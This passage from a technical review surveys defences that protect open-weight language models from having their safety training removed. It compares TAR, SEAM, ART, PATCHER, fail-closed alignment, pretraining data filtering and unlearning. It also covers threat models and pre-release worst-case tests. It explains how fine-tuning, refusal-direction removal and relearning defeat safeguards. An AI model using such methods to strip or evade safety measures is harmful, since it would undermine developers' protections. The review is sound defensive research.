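TAR did better than the other four published defences. Its worst-case StrongREJECT score was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's 0.88. After malicious attacks, the TAR model refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the unprotected model. The benefit was larger under a second version of the scoring program, which gave average scores of 0.41 for the TAR model and 0.76 for the unprotected model.

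The TAR model was also much less capable than the unprotected model, even before anyone attacked it. Its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 0.18, compared with 0.45. In 22% of its answers, it did not give the letter of an option, which the test requires. When a judge model marked the answers without requiring a letter, the score rose only to 0.24, so most of the gap came from wrong answers rather than missing letters.

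TAR's low starting utility score makes its resistance harder to interpret. The limit on lost utility was relative to each model's own starting score, so an attacked TAR model needed only about 0.16 to stay within it. The utility test had 560 questions, and at that level of accuracy the standard error is about 0.016, nearly as large as the permitted drop of 0.018. A worst-case StrongREJECT score of 0.76 from such a weak model also suggests that many of its harmful answers were confident but wrong.

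Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, to Llama-3-8B, its chat version and Qwen3-8B. On the two chat models, four of the defences left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the unprotected model's. TAR lowered this score from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama chat model and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from around 0.4 to under 0.1, and the attacks still produced average scores of at least 0.70.

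Some of these failures may be due to the settings, which came from the original papers. Ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's data, without its method, reduced accuracy just as much. The researchers therefore tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a weakened attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. They searched for the best attack again after tuning each defence.

| Defence and model | Weakened attack, before tuning the defence | Weakened attack, after tuning the defence |
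|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B base | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B chat | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Every version of both defences still scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength LoRA attack. The weakened attack resembles one that might get past a hosted service's screening, so the tuned defences could be useful there. But an attacker who has the weights doesn't need to dilute the harmful data or stop after 64 steps.

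### Attacks that involve no fine-tuning

TAR simulates fine-tuning and SEAM opposes a gradient, but removing a model's refusal direction involves neither fine-tuning nor gradients. Kuo and colleagues tested this attack on versions of Llama-3.1-8B that they had protected with the two defences. They reported success rates of 73% to 96% against SEAM and 26% to 62% against TAR, depending on the benchmark, compared with 85% to 97% for the ordinary chat model.

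These rates count a request as answered if any edited version of the model gave a harmful answer. Each version had one layer edited at one of three strengths, so a 32-layer model had 96 versions. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, this inflates the rate. If each version had an independent 1% chance of giving a harmful answer, the rate would be about 62%. Every extra answer is also another chance for the judge model to make a mistake, and an attacker would have to sort through the answers to find the useful one.

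Kuo and colleagues checked this by limiting the number of edits. They picked some at random and others by how well they worked on separate requests. The table shows attack success rates.

| Defence and benchmark | No edit | One random edit | One selected edit | Ten selected edits | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 2% | 4% | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 0% | 4% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
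| SEAM, HarmBench | 1% | 5% | 8% | 93% | 93% |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5% | 5% | 6% | 15% | 26% |
| TAR, AdvBench | 4% | 13% | 30% | 52% | 68% |
| TAR, HarmBench | 29% | 30% | 40% | 61% | 77% |

The last two TAR figures conflict with the paper's main results, which are 62% for AdvBench and 33% for HarmBench. The 33% is very unlikely to come from the same experiment, since ten of the edits already reached 61%.

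The counting method doesn't explain SEAM's poor results, since one well-chosen edit was enough for most requests on two of the benchmarks, and five were enough for 90% on the third. But with TAR on BeaverTails, the best single edit succeeded on only 6% of requests, compared with 5% for the unedited model, so nearly all of the reported 26% came from having so many attempts.

TAR's apparent strength also depends on which model judges the answers. In a later comparison on BeaverTails requests, Kuo and colleagues used a different judge model, and direction removal succeeded 83% of the time against TAR and 98% against SEAM. The attack also reduced utility little, if at all. After one selected edit, accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test went from 63.0% to 61.5% for SEAM and from 47.4% to 48.4% for TAR. The ordinary model scored 68.0%, so TAR training had lowered accuracy far more than the attack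 did.

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), a defence that simulates direction removal during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. Their program computes a refusal direction at each layer and removes the one that protects the model most. It then adjusts the weights to make harmful answers less probable even with that direction removed.

On a small Gemma 3 model, ART cut the success rate of direction removal from 93% to 49%, but the model also began to refuse 11% of harmless requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, ART cut the rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning attacks worked as well as before. Combining ART with TAR gave success rates of 67% for direction removal and 43% for fine-tuning. Those are the best combined results in the paper, but they come from an attack very similar to the one ART had simulated. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that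 control refusals in the same model, so an attacker could try others.

### How many steps a defence survives

Papers on tampering defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that outside testers had confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

The claims for TAR shrank in a similar way. In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) said that attackers could not remove its safeguards even after thousands of steps, and tested up to 5,000. In the 2025 version, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps, and most of their attacks use 500. Between the two versions, Qi, Wei and colleagues retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise. According to *A Few Steps Further*, they found that changing the random seed, the training software, the prompt format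 or the data was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

Even an accurate step count doesn't show how much data an attacker needs, because training can reuse examples. If each step uses eight examples, 500 steps on a set of 100 means going through the set 40 times. A defence that lasts 500 steps may therefore require more computing time, which Casper and colleagues point out is cheap, but no more examples.

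*A Few Steps Further* tested six defences, not including TAR or SEAM, against an attacker who keeps fine-tuning. The researchers applied the defences to four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples, with three passes through the set, at three different training speeds.

All 72 protected models were more harmful at the end than at the start. Counting any rise in StrongREJECT score is a lenient criterion, and the smallest rise was only 0.022, but the average was 0.372. The defences made almost no difference on Llama-3.1-8B at the fastest training speed, where the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the unprotected one finished at 0.528.

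The clearest exception was a defence called VAA on the Zephyr model, where the score never rose above 0.069. The defended model was less capable from the start, averaging 0.425 on four ordinary tests, compared with 0.664 for the unprotected Zephyr. In some other runs the model became harmful but also lost ability, which is a partial success for the defence. The researchers ran each combination only once, and three passes is a limited attack, so the study can't show whether VAA would withstand a longer one.

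A developer can respond by simulating longer attacks, but the attacker can still train for longer than that.

### Later defences

Three defences from 2026 each address a different weakness of the earlier ones. Outside researchers don't appear to have tested any of them yet.

PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), makes longer simulations affordable. It runs an attack of 300 steps, records the total shift in the weights, δ, and reuses that shift for many updates before running a new attack. Each update lowers

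α L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L_safe(θ)

where L_safe is the loss on safe answers and α sets the balance between the attacked and unattacked model.

The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B and a mixture of 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench after 2,000 steps.

| Source of the harmful examples | Plain safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
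| BeaverTails, also used in the simulated attacks | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

PATCHER worked well when the attacker's examples resembled those in the simulated attacks. With examples from Toxic-DPO, it did little better than plain safety training on this benchmark. An attacker can choose any public dataset, so the last row is probably the most relevant to open-weight models.

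TAR did worse than plain safety training in the PATCHER experiments, but it was the strongest existing defence against fine-tuning in the comparison by Kuo and colleagues. This may be because the PATCHER experiments began with a much smaller model that had no safety training, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues consider an initial safeguard crucial. A defence whose ranking changes this much between laboratories is hard to rely on.

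The PATCHER experiments also varied the number of examples used in the attack, which few tests of defences do. Protection was strongest against small datasets and weakened as the datasets grew. This is some evidence that training can raise the amount of data an attacker needs, at least for one small model and one kind of data.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, address the problem that deleting one direction can disable refusals. They borrow the term "fail-closed" from engineering, where it describes a system that denies access when part of it breaks. Their method finds a refusal direction, removes it during training and teaches the model to refuse without it. It then finds another direction, removes both and trains again, for ten rounds. If the columns of a matrix Q are directions of length 1, at right angles to one another, that span everything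 found so far, the edited activation is

x′ = x − QQᵀx

This is the formula for deleting one direction, extended to several.

When Coalson and Hong deleted all ten of these directions from a protected Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate rose only from 0% to 1%. The same deletion raised the rate to 97% in a comparison model whose training had removed only the newest direction in each round. So removing the directions repeatedly during training did make refusals less dependent on them. But the last five directions were hardly active when the model processed harmful requests, so deleting them was a weak test. Coalson and Hong suspect that the model had begun to encode refusals in a way that linear directions don't capture.

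The defence only slightly reduces the model's usefulness. Llama-3-8B's average on six ordinary tests went from 61.2% to 61.0%, and the share of harmless requests it answered when they looked harmful fell from 98% to 92%. Across five models, six kinds of jailbreak prompt succeeded 1.6% of the time on average.

The main experiments test jailbreak prompts and deleted directions, not fine-tuning. Having several ways to refuse wouldn't obviously help against fine-tuning, because training on a harmful answer weakens whatever makes refusal likely, however many directions are involved.

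*Gradient Immunity* (2026) changes what the developer releases. Users can train most of the weights, but the developer protects a small part that is critical for safety, for example by freezing or encrypting it. The paper excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected part, arguing that this would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. The defence therefore depends on how many resources those attacks really take, and anyone with a complete, readable copy of the weights can try them. Freezing alone is unlikely to be enough, since fine-tuning could still remove most refusals when Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety.

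## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Defences that protect refusals leave a model's dangerous knowledge in its weights. Pretraining filtering removes text on a dangerous subject before the model is first trained, so the model never learns the subject properly. Because the developer does this before releasing the model, an attacker can't skip it as they can skip the screening of fine-tuning data.

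Filtering also changes the attacker's task. Removing the model's refusals is no longer enough, because the attacker also has to supply the missing knowledge.

### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested this idea on biology. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used the full dataset for one model and removed documents on subjects relevant to biological weapons for the others.

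The researchers began with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 research papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the dataset. A small classifier then checked the rest to identify those that were really about the target subjects. Looking up words takes little computation and the classifier processed few documents, so filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

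The word list caught 98% of the target documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were target documents. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and deleted everything the list flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The "weak" filter did the same for most of training but used the classifier in the final stage, when the models trained on more specialised text.

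The researchers used WMDP-Bio to measure what the models knew. It is a multiple-choice test of harmless facts that serve as a proxy for dangerous ones. A model can score 46% on the standard version by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second version, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores 25% on both new versions.

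| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy questions, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Proxy questions, options rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Filtered models did about as well as guessing when they rated each answer option separately. When they saw the options together, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of that advantage may come from skill at multiple-choice tests. The researchers suspect this skill also explains why an attack on the models' activations was surprisingly effective when the models saw the options together but not when they rated them separately.

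General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one reading test, so it probably doesn't mean filtering improved the model. A more important limitation is that the unfiltered model had little knowledge to begin with. The researchers stopped training once it reached 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test, and it was less capable than other open-weight models of its size.

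### How much text it takes to put the knowledge back

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers from the target field, in two passes totaling about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats 305 million tokens as roughly the amount needed to restore the lost performance.

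Removing refusals takes far less text. If each of the 100 pairs that Yang and colleagues used had 300 tokens, the total would be 30,000 tokens. The biology papers contain about 150 million, or 5,000 times as many. This comparison may somewhat overstate the protection that filtering provides, because the attack used the whole collection of papers and doesn't show how well a smaller, carefully chosen set would work. Someone interested in a single procedure wouldn't need to restore the model's knowledge of the entire field.

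Computing power is not much of an obstacle. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50. The attack processed about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training.

The protection therefore depends on how hard the text is to get. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and argues that dangerous material would be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. The second point seems stronger, because the $200,000 includes test questions that an attacker wouldn't need, and the papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. Filtering probably protects best against knowledge that few people have written down. For a subject with a large public literature, collecting the text may take some effort but not much expertise.

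Maiwald and colleagues measured the cost of an attack when the attacker already has the excluded data. They trained protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, with and without viral proteins. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored the filtered models' performance on the two tasks tested for recovery. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 in the most expensive case and took at most 1.3 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the number used in pretraining.

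*Deep Ignorance* also tested whether training on false information would add protection. The researchers had another model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the false versions into the training data. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised scores on the proxy test. The researchers suspect the papers made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess.

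### Why unlearning is easier to reverse

Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result by training an existing model to do badly on a chosen subject. It is much cheaper than training a new model, and it can look just as effective until someone tampers with the unlearned model. In *Deep Ignorance*, an unlearning method called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's activations on the target subject, did slightly better than filtering when the questions listed all the answer options together. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' scores on the proxy questions unchanged.

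Fine-tuning a model to recover what it has unlearned is known as relearning. It can show whether unlearning removed the knowledge, provided the fine-tuning text doesn't contain the answers. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) split the text that a model had unlearned into two parts and fine-tuned the model on one of them. The model then produced keywords that appeared only in the other part, so it must have retained them after unlearning.

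Models can also relearn a removed subject from text outside the removed material. In another experiment in the same paper, training on harmless public text raised a judge model's average score for answers on the removed subject from 1.27 to 6.2. In *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, models that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge regained some of it after fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose data. They regained more when the new text overlapped more with the removed subject.

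Recovery can be almost complete. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning lowered the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B's score on the removed material from 78.9 to 0, and relearning brought it back to 78.2. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites work by Deeb and Roger that found recovery rates above 88% for leading unlearning methods. Like safety training, unlearning evidently leaves most of the knowledge in the weights.

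Studies that directly compare filtering with unlearning disagree about how much better filtering is. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to keep biology out of them. An unlearned model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to predict such text as well as an ordinary model, while filtered models needed 85 to 92 million.

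Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did a similar experiment with medicine and models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. For their largest models, reversing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as reversing unlearning, a much smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*. Medicine is a broad subject that appears in many kinds of documents, so the document filter may have missed more of it. The measures also differed, since Rathi and Radford tested how well models predicted medical text and *Deep Ignorance* tested how well they answered factual questions.

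An unlearned model needs 13 million tokens to match an ordinary model across a whole subject, which may seem like a lot compared with the relearning results above, but it can recover some answers much sooner.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A document about farming may contain two sentences about disease. A document filter has to keep both sentences or throw away the whole text. Rathi and Radford instead had a classifier label individual tokens as medical or not. During pretraining, the model then minimises

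L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens)

where mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the medical words but gets no training in predicting them. In a stricter version, a blank marker also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

A "compute slowdown" measures the effect of filtering. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thousandth of the computation, the slowdown is 1,000. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with the stricter token filtering. The models with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams, and their written answers to health questions were correct about a tenth as often.

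The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little the model learned in pretraining, not how much work an attacker faces. Restoring the largest model's medical ability took 13 times as many tokens as reversing unlearning, well above the 1.5 times for document filtering but far below 7,000.

Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering could still recognise questions they should refuse, even though knowing nothing about a subject might make this harder. After the same refusal training, models trained with the stricter version of token filtering refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and they didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. Models trained with document filtering did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

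### Knowledge from outside the weights

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the abstract came with the question, the filtered models did well. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself.

The researchers note that a person could do the same search, in which case the model adds little. That is true if the answer is in one readable passage. A capable model might help much more if the information is scattered across many papers that a novice couldn't follow, but the test didn't cover that case.

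Models with circuit breaking were worse at using the abstracts, so combining it with filtering defended against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

Filtering also seems to work badly against harmful behaviour that requires no special knowledge. *Safety Pretraining* filtered toxic and other harmful text, and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* reports that when models from that project were attacked by fine-tuning, the filtered versions did not consistently resist better. By contrast, *Safety Pretraining* found that its models stayed safe after harmless fine-tuning on maths problems. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that precise facts come from a small part of the training data, so a filter can remove them. A model can be insulting, or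 try to comply with a harmful request, without having learned any particular fact.

### Errors, cost and larger models

No filter catches everything, and a few missed documents may matter. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. The model's Spanish improved quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories slipped through.

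Their alternative reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text that the classifier recognises as Spanish can change only that part, which the researchers set to zero after training. Spanish text that the classifier missed also changed mostly that part, so deleting it removed much of what the model had learned from the missed text. In the Wikipedia experiment, this method slowed training on general knowledge by 6%, and relearning the removed subject took as many tokens as with the strictest filter.

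Running a filter is cheap. The one in *Deep Ignorance* took a day and a half on 80 GPUs, which would cost about $11,500 at the $4 per GPU-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. But a developer who recognises a new danger after pretraining has to train the model again to leave it out, which is expensive. Discarding text may also hurt performance more as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri (2026) found that, with enough computation, models do best when low-quality text is not filtered out. Large models could extract useful information even from very noisy data, which suggests that they might also learn more from any dangerous text that a safety filter misses.

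So far, though, experiments have found that filtering has more effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues saw the same in protein models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered versions improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins.

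It is less clear whether relearning also gets harder as models grow. The data needed to restore the lost ability, as a share of pretraining data, fell with size in Rathi and Radford's models but rose in the protein models when the task was predicting missing amino acids. All of these models are tiny by current standards.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the overlap with programming

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to remove hacking ability from a very large open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. The company said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*).

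*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its later training increased. The company traced this to security material in the reinforcement learning tasks and in the text used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training. It removed the material from both and kept the general programming tasks. Because K3.1 Pro builds on K3, it retained whatever K3 had already learned about security, so this is not strictly pretraining filtering.

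Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the security material exploited 90.5% of them within three attempts, and the released version exploited 81.0%. On the same test, K3 scored 33.3% and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

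Removing the security material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it prevented only 9.5 of the 57.2 points the model would otherwise have gained over K3, so the model kept about five-sixths of its improvement. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as fixing one, so a developer can't remove all the relevant training data without giving up a good programming model. Facts about a particular virus are easier to separate from the rest of biology than hacking is from programming.

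Other tests confirm that a lot of ability remained. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Refusals may not add much protection either. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that when British and American government evaluators tested the earlier K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks.

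Nobody seems to have measured how much security data it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points. An attacker might not bother, since the released model already succeeds on four tasks out of five.

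## Threat models and release decisions

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and what resources they have. For an open-weight model, it should assume that an attacker can remove the refusals. An attacker can do this with a few dozen public examples, with one prompt and a judge model, or with two lists of requests, and none of the defences that outside researchers have tested reliably prevents it. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore has to consider what people could do with a version that answers every request.

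### What still limits an attacker

A model's abilities limit how much it can help an attacker. When Isaac and Gervais removed the refusals of small Qwen models, the models hardly improved at security tasks, because they lacked the skill. But the models available to attackers keep getting better. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

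The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports about the same lag, with recent open-weight models performing like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that lag holds, the hacking ability of today's best closed models will be available without refusals in about half a year.

Hardware limits who can run the largest models privately. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 16 bits each, they take up 640 gigabytes, all the memory of eight data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Compressing them to 4 bits reduces this to 160 gigabytes, still far more than an ordinary desktop computer can handle. But an attacker can rent eight GPUs for $32 an hour, at the $4 per GPU-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume,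 so hardware keeps out casual users more than organised criminals.

Removing refusals used to take time and expertise. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that it had become much easier in recent months. Using the modified model well is a separate skill, because an attacker has to ask the right questions and notice wrong answers. Experts can do both, but they have less need for the model.

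Causing serious harm usually also requires steps outside the conversation with the model. Someone who wants to make a pathogen has to obtain materials and do delicate laboratory work. Computer crime requires fewer such steps, because a model connected to a terminal can run the commands itself. The security researcher Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the cybercrime economy, but that a privately run AI agent could help with many tasks at once. If Saxe is right, a threat model based only on one decisive missing skill will underestimate the effect on crime.

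A physical obstacle lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate the model's contribution to it. Suppose a project has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 3%, and a model that raises each chance to 60% increases the total to about 8%. Now suppose one of the steps is obtaining a restricted material, which the novice has a 2% chance of doing with or without the model. The model then raises the chance of completing the project from about 0.13% to 0.26%, roughly doubling a much smaller risk.

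### Deliberate and accidental removal

A developer needs separate estimates for accidental and deliberate removal of safety training, because an attacker can search for the most damaging training run and an ordinary user has no reason to. The first estimate is how much compliance with harmful requests typically rises after people fine-tune the model on common kinds of data, and the second is how much it rises after the strongest attack that testers can find.

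Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that a well-meaning person may accidentally weaken a model's safety training, then publish the model or offer it as an online service, where malicious users can find it. If the original weights are already public, this saves those users a little work. On the whole, accidental damage is a reason to give users better instructions and tests, while the decision to release a model's weights depends mostly on what a deliberate attacker could do.

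### Measuring the gap before release

Dombrowski and colleagues used the toolkit for their comparison of compliance and knowledge in Llama models. They published it so that developers could measure the "safety gap", their term for how much the product of accuracy and compliance rises when someone removes a model's refusals.

The accuracy figure comes from harmless questions on related subjects. To measure compliance, the researchers had a language model write 1,111 openly dangerous requests, of which 283 concern biological weapons, 312 chemical weapons and 516 cyberattacks.

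They tested five Llama 3 and five Qwen2.5 chat models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Besides the two deliberate attacks described earlier, they simulated accidents by fine-tuning on 50 or 1,000 examples with safe answers. Their software can remove safety training from models with up to about 300 billion parameters on one machine with eight GPUs. The largest Llama exceeds that limit, so they fine-tuned a compressed version of it and couldn't test direction removal on it.

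The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. After their safety training was removed, they complied with up to 95%. In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the largest. Before removal, the product of accuracy and compliance was below 0.05 for most models, whatever their size. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which already complied much more often than the other Llama models.

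A developer who tested only the version with refusals could conclude that the largest model was about as safe as the smallest. At 95% compliance, however, the largest would score about 0.81 and the smallest about 0.52. These scores understate the difference because they include lucky guesses. After a standard correction, the share of questions each model could answer without guessing is about 80% for the largest and 40% for the smallest.

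The removal method also affects the estimate. Fine-tuned models usually did 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals at answering harmless trivia questions, although the loss was smaller in larger models. Direction removal made little difference to the answers. Multiple-choice scores didn't reveal the loss from fine-tuning, so a developer who used only fine-tuning and multiple-choice questions could misjudge how useful a stripped model would be.

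The gap is approximate because multiplying the two figures assumes that a model is as accurate on the dangerous requests it answers as on the harmless questions, which may be too pessimistic. The study also covered just two model families, both with ordinary safety training. But the basic finding, that larger models can reveal more once they stop refusing, doesn't depend on the exact formula.

Few developers seem to have made such measurements by mid-2025. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign at that time that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but didn't publish its methods or results.

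### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published a test of this kind when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained away the model's refusals and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracked, because the model was far from a worrying level of ability in that area.

To interpret the results, the researchers compared the attacked model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

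The attacked gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below o3 on the other three. SecureBio, a nonprofit, ran four more tests, on which the attacked model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than a DeepSeek model with web browsing. On most of OpenAI's tests, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability to what was already public.

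OpenAI trained only its own model, gpt-oss, in this attack. Other open-weight models would probably have scored higher after similar training, so the comparison is more likely to overstate than understate what gpt-oss added.

The cybersecurity attack achieved less. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking-competition challenges, in which the solver must exploit a flaw to find hidden text. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing its refusals couldn't improve its scores. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

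Wallace and colleagues also asked whether repeated attempts could make up for the model's lack of skill. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before pretraining gpt-oss, but the study found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut. Halving the data evidently leaves enough to learn from, whereas *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly all of it.

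For other developers, the main lesson is to attack a model before publishing it and measure what it can then do, which refusal rates alone don't show. The test also needs a safety margin, because the weights stay public while the tools around them improve. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple agent software, and they acknowledge that better software, more varied data or further pretraining could raise the model's scores. Someone could combine a model from 2025 with agent software from 2027, and the developer could not reverse the release.

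### A trial with 153 novices

These tests measure what a model knows or can do on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead measured what people could do in a real laboratory with a model's help. The study randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

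The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials, and the companies' safety classifiers were switched off. Refusals therefore probably didn't hinder the participants much, so the trial comes close to measuring how much a model without refusals helps a novice.

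The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). On growing cells alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but chance could plausibly explain this difference.

A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were completed by more people in the AI group than in the other group. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

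The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI didn't help, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The main result is compatible with AI making completion anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. Still, the combined analysis makes a very large benefit from these models look improbable. Experts had expected such a benefit, forecasting success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

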